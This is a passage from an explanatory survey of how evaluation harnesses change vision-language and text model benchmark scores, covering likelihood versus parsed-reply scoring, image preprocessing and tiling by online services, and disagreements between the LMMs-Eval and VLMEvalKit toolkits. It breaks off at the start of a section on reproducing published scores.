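The choice between letters and texts can reverse the result of an experiment. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) studied how small text-only models change when their weights are compressed from 16 bits to 4. They tested SmolLM2-1.7B on 2,000 questions that offer a choice between a correct answer and an invented one. Compression appeared to raise accuracy by 9.8 points when they compared average log-probabilities of the answer texts, and by a statistically insignificant 0.8 points when they compared sums. When they compared letters,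 it appeared to lower accuracy by 13.6 points, or by 7.3 if they averaged over both orders of the options. The weights and questions were the same in all four comparisons, so anyone who used only one could have drawn the wrong conclusion about compression.

### Reading the probabilities in the wrong place

A harness can also compare the right tokens at the wrong point in the reply. Verma tested this on 1,000 text-only MMLU questions with a model recorded as Qwen3-14B. Some prompts used a chat template, which adds markers where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins.

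| Prompt | How the harness found the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template, no worked examples | Parsed the written reply | 77.20% |
| Chat template, five worked examples | Parsed the written reply | 75.20% |
| Plain text, five worked examples | Compared the likelihoods of the choices | 75.80% |
| Chat template | Compared the letters at the first position | 21.10% |

The gap between 75.80% and 21.10% reflects differences in the prompts as well as the scoring. The chat template doesn't explain the low score by itself, because the model did well with one when it wrote out its answers. The failure came from combining the template with a scoring rule that looks for the letter only at the start of the response. A plain prompt typically ends with "Answer:", so a letter is a natural next token. After a chat template, the model may start with a phrase such as "The answer is" before giving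 the letter. The harness still compares the probabilities of the four letters at the first position and picks the highest, even if the model was about to write something else.

How much the scoring method changes the score depends on the model. Verma scored models both by likelihood, using a chat template, and by parsing their written replies. The two scores differed by 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 points for Mistral-7B.

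In *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision-Language Models*, Li, Qiu and Xu (2026) produced the same error in a vision-language model by adding one sentence to the prompt. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 80.76% on the 4,241 test questions of ScienceQA when the harness compared the probabilities of the answer letters immediately after the options. When the prompt ended with "Let me think step by step." and the harness still compared the letters at the next token, accuracy fell to 45.48%, and "A" was the most probable letter on 94% of the questions. When the researchers let the model write out its reasoning and then parsed the answer, accuracy recovered to 75.24%, even with 215 unparseable replies counted as wrong.

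Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the model's internal state at the point where the harness had read the letters, and the classifier picked the correct option 78.94% of the time. The internal state therefore contained information about the correct answer, but this result doesn't show that the model would have used it.

The added sentence lowered the probabilities of the answer letters and also changed their ranking, in favour of "A". The low probabilities alone don't explain the failure. On the questions with images, the sentence cut the letters' combined probability fourteenfold, to about 1.5 in a billion. That implies about 21 in a billion without the sentence, yet the top letter without it was correct on 83.49% of those questions.

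The effect varied widely. The same model lost 54 points on AI2D, a benchmark about diagrams, but gained 5.8 on MMBench. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost only 3.1 points on ScienceQA's image questions. A tester can catch the worst cases by having the model write out its answers to a small sample of questions and comparing them with the likelihood results.

### Neither method always gives the higher score

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on text-only questions, using eight open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. On RedSage-Bench, a multiple-choice cybersecurity benchmark, Gemma-4-31B scored 86.6% by likelihood and 45.7% from its written replies. Qwen3.6-35B scored 59.2% by likelihood and 85.9% from its written replies, so the choice of method reversed the ranking of these two models. The other six models' scores differed by at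 most about 5 points between the two methods.

A low score from written replies may reflect a poor setup rather than a weakness of the method. On 100 computer-security questions from MMLU, Gemma-4 scored 66% when its answers were read from probabilities and 59% when they were taken from its written replies. After Berriche and colleagues standardised the prompts, generation settings and grading, its written replies scored 90%.

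Many commercial models can be scored only on their written replies, because the services that run them don't return the necessary probabilities. Berriche and colleagues left GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 out of their comparison for this reason. A post in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message stating that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models", though a user in another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, describes getting them from those models with reasoning switched off. On Google's forum, J_Kvt reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that neither model returned log-probabilities, although Gemini 2.5 Flash had. If a leaderboard scores such models on their written replies and open models by likelihood, part of any gap between the two groups may come from the difference in method.

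## How does image preprocessing change what is being tested?

*Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) introduces its tests of seven models with the example of a drone photo that measures 8000 by 6000 pixels and includes a car 20 pixels wide. Someone uploads the photo to an online vision-language model and asks what colour the car is. With a recent Claude model, Anthropic's service first shrinks the photo, which leaves the car about 6 pixels wide. With GPT-6.1 Sol at its default setting, OpenAI's service rejects the photo, so the model never answers. A benchmark would probably score both failures as zero, although neither shows whether the model can recognise a car's colour.

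### Where an image changes on its way to the model

The harness can alter an image before the model receives it, as VLMEvalKit does with the pixel limits for the Qwen-VL series described earlier. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) limited every image to 1024 pixels for all models, and they report that this did not lower overall accuracy on their benchmarks.

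The model's processor, code that the developer publishes with the weights, then converts the image into the form the vision encoder needs. LLaVA-1.5's processor reduces every image to 336 by 336 pixels, whatever size the harness sends. No step can restore detail that an earlier one removed. If the model runs online, the company's service also applies its own limits, which the tester may have little control over.

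Resizing calculates new pixels from the old ones with a filter, such as bicubic interpolation, which blends the 16 nearest pixels. Padding adds a blank border. Tiling cuts the image into pieces that the model encodes separately, usually along with a smaller copy of the whole image. Re-encoding saves the image again, often as a JPEG, which compresses it by discarding some fine detail.

For video, the harness or the processor also samples frames, passing only some of them to the model. If it takes 16 evenly spaced frames from a two-minute video, they are 7.5 seconds apart, and a three-second event can fall between two of them. Sampling more frames would shorten the gaps, but under a fixed token limit each frame would get fewer tokens. A limit of 16,000 tokens, for example, allows 16 frames of 1,000 tokens each or 160 frames of 100.

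### The limits of four services

Online services measure images in tokens. For Claude, a token covers a square of 28 by 28 pixels, and recent models accept at most 4,784 tokens per image, or about 3.75 million pixels. The drone photo has 48 million pixels, so the service has to shrink each side by a factor of about 3.6, which reduces a length of 20 pixels to 5.6. OpenAI counts patches of 32 by 32 pixels and rejects any image that needs more than 30,000. It would reject the drone photo, which needs 250 × 188 = 47,000.

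The table gives the limits that Vohra and Xu found. The last column applies them to the car.

| Service and setting | Limit per image | What a 4000 × 3000 photo becomes | Width of the 20-pixel car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, native (default) | 4,784 tokens and 2,576 pixels on the long side | 2212 × 1659 | about 6 pixels |
| Claude, standard (older models) | 1,568 tokens and 1,568 pixels on the long side | 1270 × 952 | about 3 pixels |
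| Gemini, high (default) | 1,120 tokens | about 2,300 pixels on the long side | about 6 pixels |
| Gemini, ultra high | 2,240 tokens | about 3,400 pixels on the long side | about 8 pixels |
| OpenAI, auto (default) | rejects images above 30,000 patches | 4000 × 3000 | rejected |
| OpenAI, high | 2,500 patches | 1824 × 1368 | about 5 pixels |
| Qwen, default of the hosting service | 16,384 tokens | 4000 × 3008 | about 12 pixels |

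The figures cover seven models: Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Qwen3.8-27B, which is an open model. OpenAI's guide does not cover Luna or Sol, so Vohra and Xu worked out those models' limits by experiment. Google publishes Gemini's token limits but not how many pixels a token covers, so the pixel sizes for Gemini are estimates from the reading test described below. In that test, the token count predicted from these rules matched the count the service reported for every image the services accepted.

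Companies can change these limits at any time. A tester who repeats a benchmark a few months later under the same model name could get a different score because the service now resizes images differently.

### How small can text be before a model can't read it?

Vohra and Xu modelled their reading test on an optician's letter chart. Each image shows a random five-character code on a white label, with a thick red ring around the label so that the model doesn't have to search for it. The capital letters are between 4 and 128 pixels tall, and the plain grey background comes in four sizes, from 1024 by 768 to 8000 by 6000 pixels. There are 800 images for each combination of model and setting. A reply counts as correct only if all five characters are right.

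They fitted a curve to the share of codes each model read at each text size. The "readable size" is the letter height at which the curve reaches 50%. The table gives it in pixels of the original image, for backgrounds whose long side is 1024, 4096 or 8000 pixels.

| Model and setting | 1024 | 4096 | 8000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, native | 4.7 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, native | 4.2 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
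| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, high | 4.8 | 8.2 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 4.2 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna, high | 4.1 | 10.2 | 17.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, auto | 4.3 | 4 to 6 | rejected |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high | 4.2 | 8.5 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.4 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

On the small background, all seven models could read letters 6 pixels tall or smaller. On the largest background, the models that received the image needed letters at least about three times as tall. Comparing Sol's two settings shows how much of this difference comes from the service. The auto setting keeps the image with the 4096 background at full size, and with it Sol could read letters of 4 to 6 pixels.

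Claude's two settings allow a more exact check of whether shrinking is the whole explanation. On the larger backgrounds, the native setting keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side as the standard one, so if shrinking explained everything, letters would have to be 1.74 times as tall at the standard setting. The measured ratio on the 8000 background was 1.73 for Haiku and 1.78 for Sonnet, but on the 4096 background it was only about 1.55 for both.

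Shrinking doesn't explain Qwen's results, however, because the service that hosts Qwen leaves the 4096 background at full size. The readable size was still 9.0 pixels on that background, compared with 5.4 on the small one. A large image can apparently make a small detail harder to use even when every pixel reaches the model.

### What tiling adds

The second experiment used 601 multiple-choice questions about small details in large photos, including satellite and surveillance images. The questions came from V\*Bench, HR-Bench 8K and MME-RealWorld-Lite. Vohra and Xu added the option "The image does not show enough detail to tell" to every question and counted that answer as wrong.

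They sent each photo whole and then as tiles. The tiled version had an overview followed by four overlapping pieces cut from the original, or nine if the photo was at least 4000 pixels on its long side. They also tried a two-step zoom, in which the model's first reply selected a part of the photo and a second call sent that part along with the overview. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Whole photo | Up to nine tiles | Two-step zoom |
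|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59.2 | 73.7 | 73.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4 | 83.5 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 58.6 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.1 | 80.5 | 83.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 38.6 | 65.7 | 70.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.7 | 83.7 | 82.2 |

Tiling raised the scores of the Claude and Gemini models by 11.1 to 14.5 points. Haiku with tiles scored slightly higher than Sonnet without them, although Sonnet is the larger model. Gemini's ultra high setting, which simply allows more tokens, added only 5.5 points for Flash-Lite and 3.7 for Flash.

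Restoring the detail that the services had removed explains only part of these gains. For 304 of the 601 questions, the photo reached Claude at full size, yet tiling still raised Haiku's score on them by 12.2 points and Sonnet's by 5.3. Where the service had shrunk the photo, the gains were 16.8 points for Haiku and 17.2 for Sonnet. Vohra and Xu suggest that tiling also helps because a small object fills more of each tile than of the whole photo.

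This makes it hard to tell from image sizes alone which questions need tiles. Vohra and Xu tried a rule that tiled a photo only if the service would make 16-pixel text unreadable. For Claude and Gemini, the rule left the photo whole on at least 96% of the questions, and accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower than when every photo was tiled. On V\*Bench, the median target measures 36 pixels across its shorter side, well above the readable size, but tiling raised accuracy by 8 to 18 points. The size at which a model can read a printed letter half the time does not reliably predict whether it can identify an object in a busy scene.

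### When a rejected photo counts as a wrong answer

GPT-6.1 Sol's rise from 50.7% to 83.7% has a different cause. OpenAI's default setting rejected the photo for 215 of the 601 questions, and Vohra and Xu scored each rejection as a wrong answer. On the 386 questions whose photos the service accepted, Sol scored 79.0%, or 305 correct answers. The overall score follows directly:

305 / 601 = 50.7%

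With tiles, no image was rejected for its size, and Sol answered 503 questions correctly, 198 more than before. Sol had previously answered only 81 questions about accepted photos incorrectly, so at least 117 of the extra correct answers, or 59% of the gain, came from questions whose images had been rejected. GPT-6 Luna's overall score of 38.6% would rise to about 60% if only the accepted photos were counted.

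A different harness could have given the same run a different score. If it had left out the rejected photos, Sol would have scored 79.0%. If it had passed the error messages to a fallback that picks one of four options at random, about 54 of the 215 rejections would have counted as correct, for a score of about 60%. Leaving out failures is harmless when they are rare. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2026) left out 691 failed runs out of 537,940. It is much riskier when a third of the questions fail, particularly if the failed questions have something in common. OpenAI's service rejected the photos for 144 of the 150 HR-Bench questions, so Sol's 79.0% barely reflects its performance on that benchmark.

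A service error produces an error message, but when preprocessing removes detail from an image, the model still gives a normal reply, so the failure is harder to tell apart from an ordinary mistake. An evaluator can check for lost detail by asking the same question with a crop of the image or with the image split into tiles. If the model then answers correctly, preprocessing may have removed the detail the first time.

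Vohra and Xu looked at the questions that each model got right with tiles and wrong with the whole photo. In about half of these cases, the Claude and Gemini models chose the option saying that the image did not show enough detail. The two companies' models differed in the other half. The Gemini models gave a wrong answer with a stated confidence of at least 70 out of 100 in 43% to 48% of the cases, compared with 5% to 9% for the Claude models. The accuracy score alone doesn't distinguish a model that reports it can't see a detail from one that gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

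Some of these cases must be due to chance. Each model also got between 8 and 37 questions right with the whole photo and wrong with tiles. Vohra and Xu collected only one answer per question and setting, at a low reasoning level, so they could not measure how often the answers would have changed on a second attempt.

### One image size, very different inputs

With open models, a tester can control the image size, but different models can still process images of the same size differently. Zhao and colleagues tested 26 models from the InternVL and QwenVL families, with language models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, on four benchmarks of high-resolution images. Their harness resized each image so that its longer side was between 224 and 2048 pixels, or 4096 for one version of HR-Bench, but left each model's processor unchanged.

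InternVL's processor divides an image into at most 12 tiles of 448 by 448 pixels. It sets the grid mainly by the image's shape, then stretches or shrinks the image to fill it. Each tile becomes 256 tokens, and an overview of the whole image adds another 256. QwenVL's processor keeps an image at roughly the size it receives, so a larger image produces more tokens.

Resizing an image in the harness changes Qwen2.5-VL's token count but often leaves InternVL's unchanged. If the harness shrinks a 4:3 photo to 224 by 168 pixels, InternVL enlarges it to 1792 by 1344 to fill a grid of four tiles by three, so the model receives 3,328 tokens for a very blurry picture. Qwen2.5-VL, which uses one token per 28 by 28 pixels, receives about 48. At 2048 by 1536 pixels, InternVL still receives 3,328 tokens, now with much more detail, while Qwen2.5-VL receives about 4,000. Zhao and colleagues found that going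 from 224 to 2048 pixels left InternVL's tile count unchanged for 70.2% of questions but multiplied QwenVL's token count by between 34 and 88.

They summarised the results with a formula for the error rate L, the share of questions a model gets wrong:

L = e + A / N^α + B / R^β

N is the size of the language model and R is the number of image tokens. The constant e is the error that remains however large N and R become, and A, B, α and β are fitted separately for each model series and benchmark. The typical β for QwenVL was 0.17, so doubling the image tokens removes about 11% of the last term. Going from 224 to 2048 pixels would remove roughly half of it.

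The formula fits the data well overall, but its predictions are typically off by about four points, which is too much for correcting an individual score. It also describes the effect of image size poorly for InternVL, where a larger image mostly adds detail without adding tokens. R therefore barely changes, and 9 of the 12 estimates of β reached the upper limit of the search.

Higher resolution doesn't help with every question. Zhao and colleagues tracked each question across all the sizes of a model series. Average accuracy was below 20% on about 31% of the questions, and more computation barely improved it.

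### More pixels can help, do nothing or hurt

How much image size matters depends largely on the benchmark. In *Native Visual Understanding*, Niu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compare this to a short-sighted person who, without glasses, can still recognise a dog but can't read a distant blackboard. They trained a model that accepts images at their original size and tested it at several resolutions. Its scores rose markedly with resolution on tests of reading documents, charts and text in photos, such as DocVQA, ChartQA and OCRBench, but hardly changed on broader tests such as MMBench, MME and POPE.

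Those groups are a useful guide, but they come from one model and a manual review of the questions. A second model, developed at Huawei, behaved differently on MME. *MindVL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested it with 24 combinations of minimum and maximum image size. The software enlarged images below the minimum and shrank those above the maximum. The minimum ranged from about 3,100 to 50,000 pixels, and the maximum from about 1.0 to 6.4 million.

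On MME, shrinking the images clearly raised the score. On OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, a minimum image size of about 12,500 or 25,000 pixels worked better than 3,100, but 50,000 was worse. Chen and colleagues attribute this decline to blur from enlarging small images. The minimum made no visible difference on DocVQA or InfoVQA because most of their images were already larger. The best maximum image size for those two was between 2.0 and 2.4 million pixels, well below the highest value tested. Such peaks probably occur because the model does best with images that resemble its training data.

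VLMEvalKit's minimum image size for the Qwen-VL series, about 1.0 million pixels, is 20 times the highest minimum in that experiment. MindVL uses a vision encoder taken from Qwen2.5-VL, so its OCRBench result is a reason to check whether VLMEvalKit's setting raises or lowers scores on small images. The result doesn't prove that the setting lowers them, because Chen and colleagues trained the rest of the model differently.

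A search like this can also make a comparison unfair. Suppose a developer tries 24 settings on the test questions, reports the best score and compares it with another model's published score from a single setting. Part of any lead may come from the search. Choosing the setting on separate questions would avoid this.

### Enlarging, padding and shifting an image

Several experiments changed images without adding or removing anything relevant to the answer. In *Can't Find Waldo*, Schild and de Melo (2026) tested ten open models from the Qwen, Llama, LLaVA and Pixtral families on 1,000 questions from five benchmarks. They enlarged the images by factors of 1.5 to 6 with bicubic interpolation. Some models did better at 1.5 times the original size and then declined, while others got worse immediately.

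In another test, Schild and de Melo kept the original pixels and placed the image on a larger white background. Extending both the width and the height lowered accuracy by at most 10%, but extending only one of them lowered it by 5% to 18%. The number of empty tokens doesn't easily explain this, because doubling both sides of an image quadruples its area, while doubling only the width doubles it. They conclude that unusual shapes disrupt the way models encode positions within an image. The white area alone doesn't seem to be harmful, since every model did better when the researchers painted over irrelevant parts of photos in white.

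A model that handles one image alteration well can do poorly with another. Of the questions Pixtral-12B answered correctly at the original image size, it still got 89% right on average after the images were enlarged, but only 52% after they were padded in one direction. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures were 68% after enlargement and 84% after padding. Whether a harness enlarges images or pads them to a common shape could therefore affect which of these models it favours.

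Depending on the model and the alteration, the changes also turned between 29% and 49% of the original errors into correct answers. Schild and de Melo take this as a sign that many errors come from the way models process images rather than from a lack of ability. But guessing probably accounts for a good part of it. A new random guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, and any change to a wrong answer on a yes-or-no question makes it right.

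Even tiny changes to an image can alter a model's answer. Rosenfeld and colleagues shifted images sideways by up to 16 pixels, with the pixels that left one edge reappearing at the other. They used 560 images from NaturalBench, a set of simple questions chosen to be hard for models. On average, a shift changed 8% of GPT-4o's answers and 7% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's. At least one shift changed GPT-4o's answer for 19% of the images and Gemini's for 17%.

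Scaling an image to 90% of its size changed 8% of GPT-4o's answers and 6% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's. Two harnesses with different image size limits could easily produce this difference in scale. Among the open models, the same scaling changed 8% to 9% of answers for two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, but only 2% for LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL, whose processors resize images to fixed dimensions and may cancel out most of the change. These figures count changed answers, so accuracy could change much less if similar numbers of answers become correct and incorrect. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are also far behind current models, which may be less sensitive to scaling.

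JPEG compression seems to matter less, at least on general questions. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applied 49 kinds of alteration to images from MMBench. Its strongest JPEG setting lowered accuracy by an average of 0.3 points for the Qwen3-VL models and 0.6 for InternVL3.5. But MMBench depends little on fine detail, so compression could lower accuracy more on scanned pages with small print.

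The models lost the most points under an alteration called "upsample". At its mildest level, it lowered Qwen3-VL's score by 2.3 points and InternVL3.5's by 3.8. At its strongest, it lowered each model's score by between 26 and 34 points. The strongest level deliberately degrades the image, so those larger drops don't estimate the effect of an ordinary resize. The 49 alterations also don't include replacing one resize filter or image library with another, which a software update could do without the tester noticing. The results show that models can be sensitive to resampling, but not how much switching filters or libraries would change their scores.

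### Does preprocessing belong to the model or the harness?

Image preprocessing is the argument P in the score expression introduced earlier, so any change to it counts as a harness effect. That is clearly right for a limit applied by the tester's own software, but less clearly right for a processor that comes with the model. InternVL's developers trained the model on tiles of 448 by 448 pixels, and replacing its processor would test a combination that nobody uses. It makes more sense to treat a processor at its published settings as part of the model, and any departure from those settings as part of the harness.

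With an online service, the tester can't separate the model from the service's limits, and the right way to send images depends on what the tester wants to know. A company that wants to know what will happen when its staff upload drone photos should send them whole, at the default setting, and count rejections as failures. For that purpose, 50.7% is the correct score for Sol. A researcher who wants to know whether Sol can recognise small objects once it receives them should use tiles, and 83.7% is the better score for that purpose. But that score measures Sol together with the code that cuts the tiles, so it shouldn't be listed beside another model's score on whole photos.

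The two-step zoom changes the system further, because the model also has to find the right region. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite named a valid region on only 87% of the questions, and for the rest it received the whole photo again. Its 72.2% score therefore depends on its ability to search and follow a format as well as its visual perception. A safety tester has to make the same choice about images that contain harmful text. A model may treat such an image as harmless only because the service has shrunk the text until it is unreadable.

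No setting is neutral when two open models use different image processors. The same size of image can produce 70 times as many tokens for one model as for the other, so matching the number of tokens can require images of very different sizes. A tester can fix the image size, fix the number of tokens or use each developer's recommended settings. Testers should state which they chose, because the choice may change how the two models compare.

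## Do two toolkits give the same model the same score?

LMMs-Eval and VLMEvalKit can use different prompts, image preprocessing, parsers and metrics for the same benchmark. Lee and colleagues compared the two toolkits' scores for two small open models, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. When each toolkit used its own prompts, the scores agreed to within 3 points on MMStar, POPE and RealWorldQA but differed by more than 55 points on OCRBench.

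### One instruction for every benchmark

Lee and colleagues ran each benchmark twice in each toolkit. The first run used the toolkit's own instruction, which specifies the form of the answer. On POPE, for example, LMMs-Eval specifies a single word or phrase, and VLMEvalKit specifies yes or no. The second run replaced these instructions with a uniform one, "Please Answer the question in an appropriate format." Few testers would choose that wording, so the second run mainly shows what happens when a prompt doesn't match the parser.

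They also marked all the replies with their verifier, the small language model that compares a reply with the reference answer. Each cell below shows the toolkit's score followed by the verifier's, in percent.

| Benchmark and model | LMMs-Eval, own prompt | LMMs-Eval, uniform prompt | VLMEvalKit, own prompt | VLMEvalKit, uniform prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar, 3B | 57.1 / 55.2 | 51.0 / 53.7 | 54.2 / 54.4 | 53.2 / 53.5 |
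| MMStar, 7B | 62.7 / 61.5 | 47.9 / 48.0 | 62.1 / 62.3 | 61.1 / 61.5 |
| OCRBench, 3B | 82.2 / 84.3 | 82.1 / 84.3 | 25.6 / 84.6 | 25.6 / 84.2 |
| OCRBench, 7B | 80.5 / 86.0 | 83.2 / 84.9 | 25.2 / 85.1 | 25.2 / 84.8 |
| POPE, 3B | 88.8 / 88.8 | 59.2 / 88.8 | 87.6 / 91.3 | 87.9 / 91.1 |
| POPE, 7B | 88.4 / 88.4 | 0.0 / 87.1 | 87.6 / 91.5 | 86.4 / 87.8 |
| RealWorldQA, 3B | 64.6 / 64.7 | 64.4 / 64.6 | 62.6 / 62.6 | 63.8 / 63.8 |
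| RealWorldQA, 7B | 69.2 / 69.3 | 69.9 / 70.1 | 69.7 / 69.7 | 69.5 / 69.5 |

### Did the answers get worse, or only the marks?

Within each cell, the toolkit and the verifier scored the same replies. If only the toolkit's score falls, the scoring rule is the likely cause. If both scores fall, the replies probably got worse.

The 7B model's score of 0.0 on POPE is a scoring failure. Every POPE question has a yes-or-no answer, so guessing alone would score about 50%. In one sample, the correct answer was "yes" and the model's reply began, "Yes, there is a snowboard in the image." LMMs-Eval marked this wrong, apparently because its rule compares the whole reply with the single word "yes". The 3B model presumably still gave some one-word answers, which would explain its score of 59.2%. VLMEvalKit's parser handled the longer replies and gave the 7B model 86.4%.

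VLMEvalKit's answer matching is stricter on some other benchmarks. On GQA, which asks short-answer questions about photos, the uniform instruction lowered the 7B model's VLMEvalKit score from 70.1% to 0.9%, while the verifier's score rose from 63.1% to 66.0%. VLMEvalKit marked "The ground in the picture is brown" wrong because the reference answer was just "brown".

The OCRBench gap also comes from scoring, since the verifier's scores for each model stayed within 1.2 points across all four runs. Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to different parsers, but VLMEvalKit doesn't normally give models such low scores on this test. On the OpenVLM Leaderboard, which Duan and colleagues run with VLMEvalKit, the top ten models in September 2025 scored between 807 and 950 out of 1,000, and one of them had only 3 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues ran both toolkits through their own system, OmniEvaluator,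 so the low scores could come from the connection between OmniEvaluator and VLMEvalKit. For example, OmniEvaluator might have read the score for one part of OCRBench instead of the total.

On MMStar, the 7B model's replies did get worse. With the uniform instruction in LMMs-Eval, the toolkit's score fell by 14.8 points and the verifier's by 13.5. LMMs-Eval then ranked the 3B model above the 7B model, although the 7B model led by at least 5 points in the other three runs. The instruction can't be the whole cause, because it lowered the same model's score by only 1 point in VLMEvalKit. Perhaps LMMs-Eval cut off longer replies before the model reached its answer. The verifier can't distinguish unfinished replies from wrong answers because it marks both as incorrect.

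RealWorldQA scores barely moved because both parsers accept the answer in either form.

The verifier is accurate enough to explain a 50-point gap but not a 3-point gap. On GQA with VLMEvalKit's own prompt, it scored the 7B model 7 points lower than the toolkit did, so it must have rejected at least 7% of the replies that the toolkit accepted. Both models are also small and from the same family. A model that gives short answers without being asked would probably lose fewer points under the uniform instruction.

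### A leading model with 13.3% on MMBench

OmniEvaluator also has its own versions of many benchmarks, and Lee and colleagues publish the results on a dashboard. These are five of the models, with scores in percent:

| Model | MMBench | AI2D | DocVQA | InfoVQA | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.3 | 15.2 | 36.0 | 35.7 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90.3 | 90.7 | 88.2 | 69.8 | 57.0 |
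| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.4 | 89.8 | 45.6 | 17.5 | 63.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.3 | 62.2 | 78.2 | 35.5 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 84.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is a larger and more capable model than Flash-Lite, yet it scored 77 points lower on MMBench. Lee and colleagues give no reason, but the harness probably failed. MMBench questions have at most four options, so guessing at random would score about 25%, which is more than Gemini 3.1 Pro scored. In the same paper, the model got 98.8% on MATH, a text benchmark, and was one of the most accurate graders in the verifier test. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88.3% on a later version of MMBench in VLMEvalKit.

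Most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies probably never reached the scoring code in a readable form. If its readable replies were as accurate as Flash-Lite's, only about 15% of its replies were readable (13.3 / 90.3). Its reasoning may have used up the token limit, or the service may have returned errors. Checking the stored replies would show what happened.

Claude Opus 4.8 also had odd results, coming close to the top on MMBench and AI2D but scoring far below both a 3-billion-parameter open model and Haiku, a smaller Claude model, on DocVQA. The DocVQA metric, ANLS, measures how many characters would have to change to turn the reply into the reference answer, so a correct answer inside a full sentence can score zero. Opus may have answered in sentences more often than the other two, so its low score may not mean that it reads documents worse.

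Some evaluation code is designed to score technical failures as wrong answers. According to Duan and colleagues, VLMEvalKit's scoring code for the chart benchmarks ChartX and ChartMimic now gives a zero when it hits an error and limits the time for each item. This prevents one bad item from stopping a run of thousands, but the average then includes zeros that the model may not deserve.

### The same toolkit after an update

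In the VLMEvalKit change log, Duan and colleagues describe the effect of the August 2025 parser update as a "slight performance improvement", although only the scoring had changed. They give no figures, so readers cannot adjust older scores by adding a fixed amount.

A month later, VLMEvalKit gained an option that separates a model's reasoning from its final answer before scoring. Duan and colleagues strongly recommend it for models that reason at length, but users have to turn it on. Without it, the parser can mistake a letter in the reasoning for the final answer, as it did for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking in Hasan and Lwowski's audit.

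Updates to other software can also affect scores. Duan and colleagues recommend version 4.33.0 of the `transformers` library for the original Qwen models, 4.37.0 for LLaVA and at least 5.2.0 for Qwen3.5. A tester who follows this advice can't run all three model families in the same installation.

The developers of LMMs-Eval checked the effect of one major update by scoring the same models with versions 0.3 and 0.4. They ran Qwen2.5-VL-3B in two ways, with ordinary PyTorch code and with vLLM, a program that runs models faster. These are some of the results, with the older version first:

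| Benchmark | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, PyTorch | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, vLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealWorldQA | 66.27 → 66.27 | 59.08 → 59.08 | 60.00 → 59.22 |
| AI2D | 81.35 → 81.35 | 78.66 → 78.89 | 79.05 → 78.95 |
| MMMU | 42.44 → 41.67 | 44.00 → 42.22 | 43.33 → 43.22 |
| MathVerse | 30.53 → 29.52 | 36.22 → 33.43 | 30.28 → 31.78 |
| MIA-Bench | 76.25 → 77.63 | 77.98 → 80.85 | 53.83 → 55.15 |

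The update changed little. For LLaVA-OneVision, seven of the thirteen scores were identical to the last digit. The six that changed include the scores on all four mathematics benchmarks. Version 0.4 grades those benchmarks with a language model through new shared code, so the grading probably caused at least part of the change.

The larger difference is between running Qwen with vLLM and with PyTorch. On MIA-Bench, which tests instruction following, the same weights scored 24 points lower with vLLM in version 0.3 and 26 points lower in version 0.4. The developers conclude that results are consistent between versions, which is mostly true, but they don't explain the gap between vLLM and PyTorch. Different generation settings, such as the length limit, are one possible cause.

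Updates can also fix errors that earlier users never noticed. *Releases*, EvolvingLMMs-Lab's change log for LMMs-Eval, describes a bug in the cache, which stores replies for reuse. When a tester sampled several replies to each question to measure how much they varied, the cache returned the first reply every time, so the model would have appeared perfectly consistent. Other fixes removed a duplicate image marker from the prompt for InternVL3 and corrected how images were matched to questions when Qwen2.5-VL processed several at once. The log doesn't show how much these errors had changed scores.

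Version 0.6 of LMMs-Eval also added "VLMEvalKit-compatible" variants of MMMU and MMStar for Qwen models. These variants should make results easier to compare across the two toolkits, but a score described as "MMStar, scored with LMMs-Eval" can now come from more than one setup.

A score can become hard to reproduce even if the toolkit's code stays the same. Many LMMs-Eval tasks use OpenAI models as graders, and OpenAI retires old models. In the notes for version 0.6, its developers recommend newer graders but keep the old ones as defaults, because a change "would silently alter scoring behavior for existing benchmarks". Once OpenAI shuts down a grader, a tester has to use another one, and the new score is not strictly comparable with the old one.

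### When published scores can't be reproduced

On its project page, LMMs-Eval blames differences between evaluation pipelines when teams get different numbers on the same benchmark, and calls the problem "a systemic failure". The developers' own attempts to match published scores have had mixed success. For version 0.5, EvolvingLMMs-Lab compared LMMs-Eval with published results on four text-only benchmarks:

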